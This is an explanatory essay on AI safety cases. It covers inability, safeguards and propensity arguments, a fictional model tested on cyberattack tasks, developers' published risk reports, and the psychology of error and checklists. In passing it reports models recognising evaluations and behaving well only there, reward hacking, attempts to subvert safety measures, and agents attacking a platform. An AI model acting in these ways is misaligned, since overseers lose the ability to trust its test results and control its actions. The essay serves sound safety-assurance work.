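# Errors of judgement in AI safety cases and how developers can avoid them

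## What is a safety case, and how is one built for an AI system?

A safety case is an organised argument in which a developer uses evidence to show why its system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. The nuclear power, aviation and defence sectors have used safety cases for decades. More recently, AI developers and governments have adopted them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

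People who write a safety case can mistype a figure or forget a step. They can also do everything they set out to do and still reach a false conclusion, because they measured the wrong thing or were wrong about how the system would behave. This second kind of mistake is an error of judgement, and it can occur wherever the writers have to decide what to test and what to assume.

### The parts of a case

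The *top-level claim* of a safety case is the statement about safety that its authors want to establish. They break it down into *sub-claims*, smaller statements that together would make it true, and continue until they reach statements that *evidence* can support directly. The *context* describes the system, the people who can use it and the protections around it. The *assumptions* are statements the authors take as true without proving them in the case.

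*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) fills in these parts for an imaginary model. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The assumptions include a margin for the better prompts and surrounding software that users might devise over a year, and the developer must write a new case once progress has used up that margin. The evidence includes a report on the tests, with the script that ran them, and a record of which experts helped to set the danger thresholds. The paper does not claim that a case of this kind would be sound, even for models of the near future.

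A failure to find something can also be evidence. In a 2024 post, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the example of a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, trying and failing to break a safety measure. This result is weak evidence if the team was unskilled or had no reason to try hard, so the safety case also needs an argument that the search was good.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. If nobody can answer it, the claim it bears on loses some or all of its support, even when the defeater doesn't show that the system is dangerous. Developers can search for defeaters before they rely on a case.

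A safety case differs from a file of test results or a checklist of good practice because it makes an argument. Buhl and colleagues say this argument must be about outcomes ("the system is safe enough") and not the process ("we ran the best available tests"). The burden of proof lies with the developer, since the system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. Other definitions also set standards for the argument's quality. The British defence standard that AISI cites requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case", while Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call for a "defensible" argument that the system is acceptably safe to deploy. The argument can be drawn as a tree of claims using standard notations. AISI was unsure how much of that structure AI needs, because most of the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments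 however the argument is laid out.

### Where safety cases came from and who uses them

Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport once showed that their products were safe by following specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. It spread to defence, aerospace and, more recently, autonomous vehicles. In the usual process, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to build, buy or license a system. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the case, and a board or regulator then relies on it to decide. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Critics of safety cases say that an adequate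 one is so hard to write and review that the document can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe that they do.

### The kinds of argument made for AI systems

A developer making an *inability argument* claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, even if it or its user tried. In a *safeguards argument*, the developer accepts that the model might be capable of the harm but claims that measures such as filters, monitoring and restricted access would prevent it. In a third kind, which can be called a *propensity argument*, the developer claims that the model would not use its dangerous capabilities because its training has left it with no inclination to. This last kind is the most contested, because researchers disagree about whether sufficiently capable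 models will try to subvert safety measures.

The inability argument is the simplest, and the one that developers' early safety policies implied. The developer first picks a harm and works out which capabilities a model would need to cause it. For each capability, it then sets a threshold below which it considers the danger acceptable. Next, it tests the model and finds that the scores fall below the thresholds. Finally, it infers that the model lacks the capabilities and that the harm will therefore not follow. The tests are measurements, but the other steps are judgements, so a developer can run the tests correctly and still have the wrong thresholds.

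For this reason, Buhl and colleagues distinguish the safety case from the *safety framework*, a company-wide policy on which risks to assess and what to do about them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a company-wide document of this kind, its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices line up with Californian and European rules. A developer that shows its model is under the thresholds in its own framework has shown that it followed its policy, but a safety case must also explain why a model under those thresholds is safe enough to release.

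Inability arguments also stop working as models become more capable. In 2024, AISI judged that the models of that time lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough for those risks. Once a model does well on those tests, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's inclinations, and evidence about these is harder to get.

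### A small fictional case

Suppose a developer wants to release Wren, an invented model, through a public chat service. One of its worries is that people with no training in computer security will use Wren to attack other people's systems. The developer's staff give Wren 40 test tasks, each representing work that an attacker might have to do. Wren solves 2 of them. The staff then write the following inability argument.

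| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Wren gives novices no meaningful help with cyberattacks. |
| Context | The released version of Wren, in a public chat service, with users who have no security training. |
| Sub-claim 1 | Wren can do very little of the work that a cyberattack requires. |
| Sub-claim 2 | A model that can do so little of this work gives a novice no meaningful help. |
| Evidence | Wren solved 2 of 40 test tasks (5%). |
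| Coverage assumption | The 40 tasks are a fair sample of the work for which a novice would need help. |
| Effort assumption | The testers got as much out of Wren as a determined novice could. |
| Threshold assumption | A model that solves fewer than 20% of such tasks (8 of 40) gives no meaningful help. |

The evidence supports the first sub-claim only if the coverage and effort assumptions hold. Without them, the result of 2 out of 40 describes only one set of tasks on one occasion. The second sub-claim depends on the threshold assumption, and no test result in the case is evidence for or against that assumption.

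A reviewer might first ask whether 40 tasks are enough. If they are a random draw from a much larger set of relevant tasks, and success on one is independent of success on another, then a standard calculation (the exact binomial interval at 95% confidence) puts Wren's true success rate between about 0.6% and 17%. Even the upper end is below the 20% threshold, so chance in the draw is unlikely to be hiding a success rate above it. However, the calculation relies on the coverage assumption and has no bearing on the other two assumptions.

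Suppose a colleague notices that the testers let Wren attempt each task only once, while a user of the chat service can try as often as he likes. This is a defeater, because it removes the support for the effort assumption. The score is still 2 out of 40 and the arithmetic is still correct, but the top-level claim is no longer justified unless the developer repeats the tests with more attempts or finds another reason to believe it.

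### What developers publish now

In 2024, safety cases for AI were mostly still plans. AISI cited Anthropic, whose sketch of rules for more dangerous models included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind, which listed a safety case checked by a red team among its deployment measures. AISI also thought developers could not yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time.

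Anthropic has since published documents that are structured much like safety cases but have a different name. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses the danger of misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend) in a core argument with eight numbered claims. These include all the kinds of argument. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an inability argument. Claim 3, a propensity argument, is that undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from certain other forms of misalignment. Another claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient, an assumption that authors could easily leave unstated.

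Four sub-claims support Claim 3. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the present models and its tests of their alignment. In each sub-claim, Anthropic rates the danger, or the chance that training produced it, as "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", yet Claim 3 itself says "very unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only to the extent that they are independent. If a single fault, such as a model recognising tests and behaving well in them, could undermine several of the sub-claims at once, their combined support is weaker than it looks. Anthropic acknowledges, among the argument's limitations, that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes.

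Published cases also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the August document downgraded a verdict Anthropic had reached in February.

OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and conceded that new complexity emerges with each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

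The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of misalignment incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the technical guidelines say developers should stop rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models train) to find gaps. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter and set up an alert that automatically pauses a run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) highlighted the operational guidelines on written dissents, a full account of the remaining risk, and approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or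 public deployment.

Most of these items are practices, and by Buhl and colleagues' definition a list of practices is not yet a safety case. Unalterable records and a well-tested sandbox are good evidence, but someone must still argue from them that a particular training run is safe enough. Mowshowitz thought the list was far better than the current situation, though he doubted that all of it together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

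In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies on containment and monitoring, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, the safety case depends more on its alignment.

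Two days earlier OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for assessments "complementing our safety cases". Apollo's assessment shows how an outsider can examine a safety argument that has been divided into claims. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will examine four: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring such behaviour out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam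 Altman, had promised in September.

This remains largely voluntary, though pressure for rules is growing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on November 30 that US law require a risk assessment before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress, each of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

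## How do slips, lapses and errors of judgement differ, and who notices each?

An auditor checking a safety case may find a wrong figure, a missing test or a conclusion that does not follow. How likely the writers were to notice the fault themselves depends on what caused it. The usual way of sorting such faults comes from psychology. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers collected everyday errors, such as a woman pouring orange juice into her coffee mug, and then used what they learned to study industrial and transport disasters.

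### Slips and lapses

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He explained slips by noting that skilled people do not plan each movement. They form a general intention, such as driving home, which activates learned routines that Norman calls schemas. Each routine then starts when the situation matches its conditions well enough.

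Suppose the driver wants to buy fish on the way home. The route to the fish shop is almost the same as the route home, so an extra routine has to start where the two routes split. If that routine is not active enough when he gets there, the familiar one continues and he arrives home without fish.

Slips can also begin when a person misreads the situation. In one experimental text editor of Norman's time, a user who typed "edit" while the program was expecting a command destroyed the whole manuscript. The user typed the right thing for the situation he thought he was in. Norman counts this as a slip, although it comes close to an error of judgement.

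Norman also drew on incidents published by the British psychologist James Reason. Reason (2008) says in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that in about 40% of absent-minded slips, a strong habit takes over from the intended action. One example is a bus driver in Wales who, in 1982, tried to take a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker. Six people died. Reason warns against assuming that a terrible outcome must have been caused by an equally terrible error.

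The 40% figure warrants some caution. Norman declined to give percentages for his incidents because observers choose what to write down and miss much of what happens. Reason's early data had the same weakness because, as he recalls in *From little slips to big disasters* (2017), he collected them through diaries and questionnaires.

A lapse is a failure of memory. Norman classed forgotten intentions and skipped steps as slips, while Reason calls them lapses. To take a step, a person has to plan it, remember the intention until the right moment, perform it and check that it happened. A person can miss the step at any of these stages, so Reason expects omissions to be the most common kind of error. They are also harder to notice than wrong actions. Norman observes that if someone forgets both the step and the intention to take it, little remains to alert that person or anyone watching.

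### Errors of judgement

Reason separates the types by asking whether the person meant to act, whether the actions went as planned and whether they achieved what the person wanted. Actions that did not go as planned are slips or lapses. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve the goal, the plan itself was probably inadequate, and Reason calls the error a *mistake*. *Human Error Types* quotes his book *Human Error* (1990), which places mistakes in "the judgmental and/or inferential processes" by which people choose a goal or the means to reach it. "Error of judgement" is a clearer name, because in ordinary English a typing error is also a mistake. Norman had deliberately left such errors out of his classification, which takes the person's goals and decisions as given.

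Reason's question about the outcome can mislead when the subject is safety, because a bad plan can succeed by luck and a good one can fail. A better test is whether the plan and the beliefs behind it were sound. By that test, a developer that releases a dangerous model because of a false argument has made an error of judgement even if nobody ever misuses the model.

To divide mistakes further, Reason used the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer. According to De Montfort University's *Types of Error*, Rasmussen (1983) described three levels of behaviour, which interact with one another:

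- Skill-based behaviour is highly practised and largely automatic.
- In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar kind of situation and applies a stored rule.
- In knowledge-based behaviour, a person has to work out from general knowledge what is happening and what to do.

Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level, and mistakes occur at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels.

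Someone who makes a *rule-based mistake* thinks he is dealing with a familiar problem. He may apply a good rule where it does not fit, like a doctor who diagnoses flu in a feverish child during an epidemic when the child has meningitis. He may also have learned a bad rule. Before the Clapham rail disaster, a technician rewiring a signal box bent back the old wires instead of removing them, because that was how he always did it. Reason also counts failing to apply a good rule as a rule-based mistake.

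A person makes a *knowledge-based mistake* when they have no rule for a new situation and must improvise. Reason considers errors certain in these conditions, because people usually find the answer only by trial and error.

His medical examples show all four types. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A doctor who adjusts an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease but uses the wrong formula has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because he doesn't know that kidney disease requires it has made a knowledge-based mistake.

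Developers of AI systems can make both kinds of mistake. They carry tests and thresholds over from one model to the next, although the new model may differ in ways that matter. They also have to answer questions that no established rule covers, such as how far to trust the good behaviour of a model that recognises tests. Reason argues that when people lack the information they need, they fall back on whatever response is familiar and common in that setting. A team writing a safety case may therefore fall back on the previous one.

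### Deliberate violations

A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure. Reason writes in *From little slips to big disasters* that the need to separate violations from unintended errors became clear in the mid-1980s, largely through analyses of the Chernobyl disaster.

A violation can look like an error in the written record. Suppose a developer releases a model without repeating a test on the final version. If the staff meant to repeat it and forgot, they had a lapse. If their procedure left the decision to them, and they wrongly concluded that the latest changes were too small to matter, they made an error of judgement. If they knew that the procedure required the test and skipped it to meet the release date, they committed a violation. Reason notes, however, that a failure to follow a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

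Violations need a different explanation. The staff who skipped the test had a reason to break the rule, rather than a lack of attention or knowledge. To prevent a repeat, a manager has to deal with that reason, whether it was the deadline or a procedure that nobody could follow in the time available.

Someone who commits a violation also knows what he is doing, so a colleague can discover the violation by asking, provided the answer is honest. Someone who has made an error of judgement can answer every question honestly without revealing the error, because he believes he was right.

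### Modelling errors and conceptual errors

Rasmussen's levels describe how a person was thinking. For a safety case, it is also useful to divide errors of judgement by what the person was wrong about.

A developer makes a *modelling error* when its representation of the system, its surroundings or its risks differs from reality in a way that changes the conclusion. Every representation leaves something out, and some omissions, such as the colour of the server racks, don't affect the conclusion. Omitting a way for outsiders to reach the model may be an error.

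A developer makes a *conceptual error* by using a term, category or inference that does not suit the question. For example, they may use a measure that does not track the danger it is supposed to represent. The conclusion can then be false even if every fact in the case is correct.

Perfect information about the world would correct a developer's modelling error, but a conceptual error could remain, because the developer might still use the information to answer the wrong question. This test is rough, and in practice the boundary can be unclear, since people often discover that a concept is unfit only when they learn new facts.

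Each row of the table adds one of these errors to a safety case for Wren, a fictional model. In the original example, Wren scored 2 out of 40, which was below the developer's 20% limit for meaningful help to novices.

| What the staff did | Type of error | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| They typed 2 when the test log showed 12 solved tasks. | Slip | The true score is 30%, which is over the 20% limit. |
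| They tested an early version and forgot to repeat the tests on the final one. | Lapse | The score of 5% describes a different model from the one they release. |
| They used a 20% limit set for older models, which could only give advice, although Wren can also run programs. | Rule-based mistake and conceptual error | The share of tasks solved no longer measures how much help a novice gets. |
| They believed that the 40 tasks represented real attacks, but the tasks left out an important part of the work. | Knowledge-based mistake and modelling error | The score gives no information about the missing part. |

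The 20% limit may have been reasonable for the older models, which only gave advice. A novice still had to carry out every step himself, so a model that could help with only a few steps left him stuck at the rest. Wren can carry out the steps it has mastered itself, repeatedly and against many targets. If these are the steps that novices find hardest, Wren could give a lot of help while solving only 5% of the tasks. The staff copied the limit and compared the score with it correctly, but the comparison no longer tests the top-level claim.

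For the error about real attacks, suppose that each of the 40 tasks sets one problem on one small computer. Real attackers spend much of their time combining minor weaknesses across a large network, which none of the tasks requires. More tests of the same sort would not help. If Wren solved 20 of 400 such tasks, the calculation that gave a range of 0.6% to 17% for 2 out of 40 would give about 3% to 8%. The staff might well feel more confident with this more precise estimate of Wren's success on small, separate problems, but they would still know nothing about its ability to attack a network.

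The two divisions do not always match as they do in the table. If the staff had copied the 40 tasks from an earlier case out of habit, their belief that the tasks represented real attacks would have been a rule-based mistake but still a modelling error.

### Who notices which errors

People catch many of their own slips, sometimes before they have finished making them. One person in Norman's collection stopped when he was about to pour tea into an opened can of tomatoes. In an early study of aircraft cockpits, which Woods and Cook describe in *Perspectives on Human Error*, pilots fairly often misread instruments or operated the wrong control, especially when they were busy, but they often noticed these errors before they caused harm.

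The psychologist Abigail Sellen collected nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes for her diary study, *Detection of Everyday Errors*. People noticed errors from the action itself, from its result, or because something in their surroundings prevented them from continuing. But a diary cannot show what share of errors people catch, because they cannot record the ones they never notice. To measure that share, a researcher needs another way of knowing which errors occurred.

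David Woods (1984), a researcher who studies how people operate complex systems, analysed 99 simulated emergencies involving 23 experienced nuclear power plant crews. The crews detected about half of their errors of execution but none of their misdiagnoses of what was wrong with the plant. People from outside the crew had to discover those. The crews tended to keep a wrong diagnosis even as evidence against it accumulated.

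In these cases, the rest of the crew did not correct the wrong diagnosis either. They had been looking at the same instruments and listening to the same discussion. This suggests that review by other members of the team that wrote a safety case may be a poor way to find errors of judgement. The comparison is imperfect, because a crew has little time to reconsider in an emergency, while developers can take days or weeks over a safety case. However, whoever sets up a simulated emergency knows the right diagnosis, whereas nobody has the right answer when a developer asks whether its tests represent real attacks.

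People working without such time pressure also miss many of their errors. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), ten people thought aloud while solving two statistical problems, and ten were told to check each substep before continuing. The participants detected 25 of 56 errors (45%). About half of the detected errors were computational. This may mean that computational errors are easier to detect, or only that people make more of them.

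People in the study most often found their errors because a computation had produced an extreme value. Someone who misplaces a decimal point may get an obviously absurd result, but choosing the wrong statistical method can produce an ordinary number. Instructions to check led people to eliminate nine errors.

Spreadsheets are closer to the work of writing a safety case, because people build them over hours or days and others then rely on the totals. Raymond Panko, who studies information systems at the University of Hawaii, developed a classification with his colleague Halverson in 1996 that divides errors leading to wrong numbers into three kinds:

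- *Mechanical errors* are errors such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell.
- *Logic errors* are errors of reasoning that lead to a wrong formula.
- *Omission errors* leave out something that the spreadsheet should contain.

Mechanical errors are mostly slips, and logic errors are mostly errors of judgement. An omission is a lapse if the person forgot the item, and an error of judgement if they never realised it belonged there.

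*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2015) concludes from the research that errors are rare in any one cell, but that a large spreadsheet is very likely to have at least one wrong final figure. The risk grows with the number of cells a figure depends on. If each cell has a 1% chance of containing an error, and errors are independent and do not cancel out, a total that depends on 100 cells has about a 63% chance of being wrong, and one that depends on 300 cells has about a 95% chance.

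The chance of an error also depends on the kind of work. According to Panko's figures, people make errors in 0.2% to 0.5% of mechanical actions, such as typing, and in 2% to 5% of more complex units of thought, such as writing a sentence. The second rate is about ten times the first, but the comparison is rough because writing a sentence takes much more work than pressing a key.

Panko also finds that errors are extremely difficult to detect. In an earlier experiment (1999), 60 students looked for eight errors he had planted in a spreadsheet. Working alone, they found 63% of them. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three and found 83%. The groups discovered no new errors and improved only by pooling what their members had already found.

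If each student had had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, groups of three that pooled their findings would have found about 95% of the errors. They found far fewer, which suggests that some errors were hard for everyone, and Panko found that certain types were especially difficult. Adding reviewers to a safety case therefore helps less than you would expect from their number, particularly if they have similar training and look for the same things.

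None of these studies involved an AI safety case. Woods compared types of error directly but under the pressure of an emergency, while Panko's participants were students checking a spreadsheet they had not built. Still, the evidence consistently shows that people miss a large share of errors even when they are trying to find them. Woods's results give the clearest reason to think that people are less likely to notice their own errors of judgement than their own slips or lapses.

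### Why a wrong belief gives no warning

Norman's theory explains part of this difference. To notice a slip, a person must compare what he did with what he meant to do. If the intention itself is wrong, the action matches it, so the comparison does not reveal the error.

The comparison also has to take place at the right level. Norman describes a driver who wanted his passenger to adjust the mirror on the right side of a van but asked him to adjust the window. The passenger was confused, and the driver repeated the request several times without realising he was using the wrong word. Norman thinks the driver was monitoring whether he pronounced the word properly, which he did. Developers can make the same sort of error when they check a safety case. Staff who verify that every figure in Wren's case matches the test log are doing useful work, but that check cannot show whether the belief about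 real attacks is wrong.

Mistakes can therefore "pass unnoticed for long periods", as Reason writes in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. He adds that people may disagree about them even after someone points them out, because it is not always obvious what the ideal plan would have been. The staff can check the log to settle whether they typed 2 instead of 12. But competent specialists can disagree about whether 40 tasks are a fair sample of what attackers do, so the staff can reasonably reject the criticism that the sample is unfair.

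People can still notice that a belief is wrong when a result surprises them, as extreme values did in the statistics problems. But what surprises them depends on what they expect. Staff who believe that Wren is weak expect a low score, so a score of 2 out of 40 looks right to them. Their expectations can hide slips as well as errors of judgement. If someone had typed 22 instead of 2, the staff would probably have checked the log at once, but they may miss a 2 typed instead of 12 because they expect a low score. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, makes the problem worse.

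Events after the release may not reveal the error either. Suppose a developer believed that its model met the limit Buhl and colleagues set for their imaginary model, a one in ten million chance of a catastrophic event per year, but the true chance was 1,000 times higher, or one in ten thousand. The chance of ten years passing without such an event would still be about 99.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely whether the developer was right or wrong, even though they would feel like confirmation.

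### The objection from hindsight

The safety researchers Woods, Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker object to the label "human error" itself, arguing that people usually apply it in hindsight, after something has gone wrong. Psychological experiments support part of this argument. Fischhoff (1975) found that people who know an outcome exaggerate how predictable it was. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people judge the quality of a decision partly by its outcome, even though the person deciding could not have known it. Warning people about the effect of hindsight does not remove it.

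The label can also end an investigation too soon. In 1796 the British astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations did not match. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later compared observers and found wide differences between them. Their method required them to combine the sound of a pendulum clock with what they saw through a telescope, and people did this differently. Dismissing Kinnebrook had not solved the problem, but better methods did. Researchers could similarly trace the errors of the pilots who operated the wrong controls to the layout of the cockpit.

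Hollnagel prefers the term "erroneous action" because it describes what happened without implying that the person was the cause. Dekker wants investigators to find out why an action made sense to the person who took it.

The objection applies to safety cases too. Suppose the developer releases Wren and a novice uses it to break into a hospital's network. An inquiry might decide that anyone should have seen that 40 small, separate problems could not represent a real attack. Woods and his colleague De Keyser proposed a fairer standard, asking what similar practitioners would have thought or done in the same situation. If several independent evaluators would have chosen much the same 40 tasks, the whole field lacked the necessary knowledge. Replacing the developer's staff would then have made no difference, although the safety case's conclusion would still have been false.

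Defenders of the classification can accept most of this. Slips and errors of judgement differ in how the action relates to the intention, and neither requires an accident or someone to blame. An auditor can find both in a safety case before the model's release. Reason also rejects the idea that error is a moral failing. He argues that even the best people can make the worst errors, and that it is possible to change the conditions in which people work but not human nature.

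Woods made a similar distinction when he counted errors of execution and misdiagnoses separately. He and his colleagues regard wrong intentions as especially dangerous because their effects spread. A crew that has misunderstood the situation may leave out the right actions and take others that make things worse. Similarly, if Wren's developer wrongly believes that the model is weak, it may give the model to more people, monitor it less and cancel further tests.

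The classification is useful mainly because different errors need different remedies. A second person who compares the table with the test log can catch 12 typed as 2. A checklist or automatic reminder can prompt staff to repeat the tests on the final version, but it wouldn't help if they knowingly skipped the tests because of a deadline. Finding the fault in the 20% limit requires someone to ask where it came from and whether it suits a model that can run programs. The belief about the 40 tasks needs scrutiny from someone who knows how real attacks work and did not help choose the tasks.

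These errors are harder to classify from a finished document. A laboratory researcher can watch someone mistype a formula, but an auditor who finds the same formula in a spreadsheet months later may be unable to tell whether its author mistyped it or reasoned badly. To identify the cause, the auditor needs the test logs, the earlier drafts, the reasons for choices such as the 20% limit, and a chance to question the people who made those choices.

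## Which errors do checklists and procedures catch?

A checklist is a short list of steps or conditions that people go through at a set point in their work. Aviation adopted checklists early. In October 1935 the new Boeing bomber that later became the B-17 crashed on a test flight for the US Army because the crew had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. Army test pilots then listed steps that every pilot already knew, such as unlocking the controls and closing the doors, and used the list to fly the model safely. The crew's error was a lapse, so a reminder was a good remedy. A safety case can also fail because its writers believed something false, and it is much less obvious how a checklist could prevent that.

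### How a checklist works

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At the second pause, everyone gives their name and role. The team then confirms the patient's identity, the operation and its site on the body, and that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the last hour. At the third, a nurse confirms that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete.

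The list helps people remember steps they would otherwise forget. Pausing before the incision also helps, because busy people tend to carry on with whatever they usually do next, and a mistake about which knee to operate on is still easy to correct at that point. Finally, a colleague has to confirm the step, which she can do by looking at the mark on the patient's leg, without knowing what the surgeon was thinking.

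A checklist works when somebody knew in advance that a step would matter and the people in the room can see whether it has happened. A sponge count in surgery meets both conditions. The WHO surgical checklist leaves out the question of whether the patient needs the operation, which does not meet both. If the surgeon has made the wrong diagnosis, the team can truthfully confirm all 19 items and still perform the wrong operation.

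The surgeon Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the WHO study, distinguishes two kinds of checklist. With a read-and-do list, a person reads each item and carries it out before moving on to the next, which suits unfamiliar procedures and emergencies. With a do-and-confirm list, experienced people work from memory and then stop to check that they have left nothing out. Staff testing Wren, the fictional model in the 40-task safety case, might use a read-and-do list to set up the tests and a do-and-confirm list before they send the case to a reviewer.

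Other lists consist of questions meant to make people think, such as "What else could explain this?" The WHO checklist includes a few items like this. For example, the surgeon reviews possible critical and unexpected steps before the incision. A colleague can confirm that the surgeon spoke, but not that the surgeon thought of the right dangers, because such an item depends on the knowledge of the person answering it.

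Software can sometimes replace a checklist step that has an observable answer. A hospital scanner can compare the barcode on a patient's wristband with the medicine prescribed. A developer's release system could compare an identifier calculated from the tested model's files with that of the model about to go public, and stop the release if the two differ. This protects against people ticking a box without looking, though somebody still has to decide which comparisons the software should make.

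### What happened when hospitals introduced checklists

Haynes and colleagues studied eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to Canada. They tracked 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The researchers also tracked six safety steps, including the sponge count and the timing of antibiotics. Staff completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%. So the list helped people remember, although they still missed at least one step for 43% of patients.

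Better memory cannot explain all of the improvement. At one hospital, staff were already taking all six steps for 94% of patients and continued at the same rate, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have improved teamwork, or something unrelated to the checklist may have changed. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so its results cannot show which explanation is right. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew that researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer in the operating room did not account for the result, but staff with no observer present could still have known about the study.

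A much larger test soon followed in Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months afterwards, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. After adjusting for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

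The lists may still have had a modest benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. But with so many procedures, a benefit as large as the one in the WHO study should have been visible.

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported a large and lasting fall in infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins near the heart. The project, in Michigan, focused on five known precautions, such as washing hands, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine and removing lines that patients no longer needed. In 103 intensive-care units, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The estimated reduction was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences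 between hospitals.

The checklist was only one part of the Michigan programme, though it often gets the credit for the result. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work and trained them. Staff put the necessary supplies together on a cart, and they could stop a colleague who skipped a precaution, except in an emergency. Teams received their infection numbers every month. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. Only 19% of the hospitals had been including this antiseptic in the kits for inserting lines, and a checklist can't get doctors to use an antiseptic that their hospital hasn't bought.

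Pronovost and colleagues did not assign units to the programme at random, measure how well staff followed it, or separate the effects of its parts. Only 55 of the 103 units supplied figures from before the programme began. The result was similar, however, when the researchers analysed only units with complete records.

### Why the results differ

Urbach and colleagues suggest two possible explanations in the title of a follow-up article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?* Either the earlier studies exaggerated what a checklist can do, or the Ontario hospitals did not use theirs properly.

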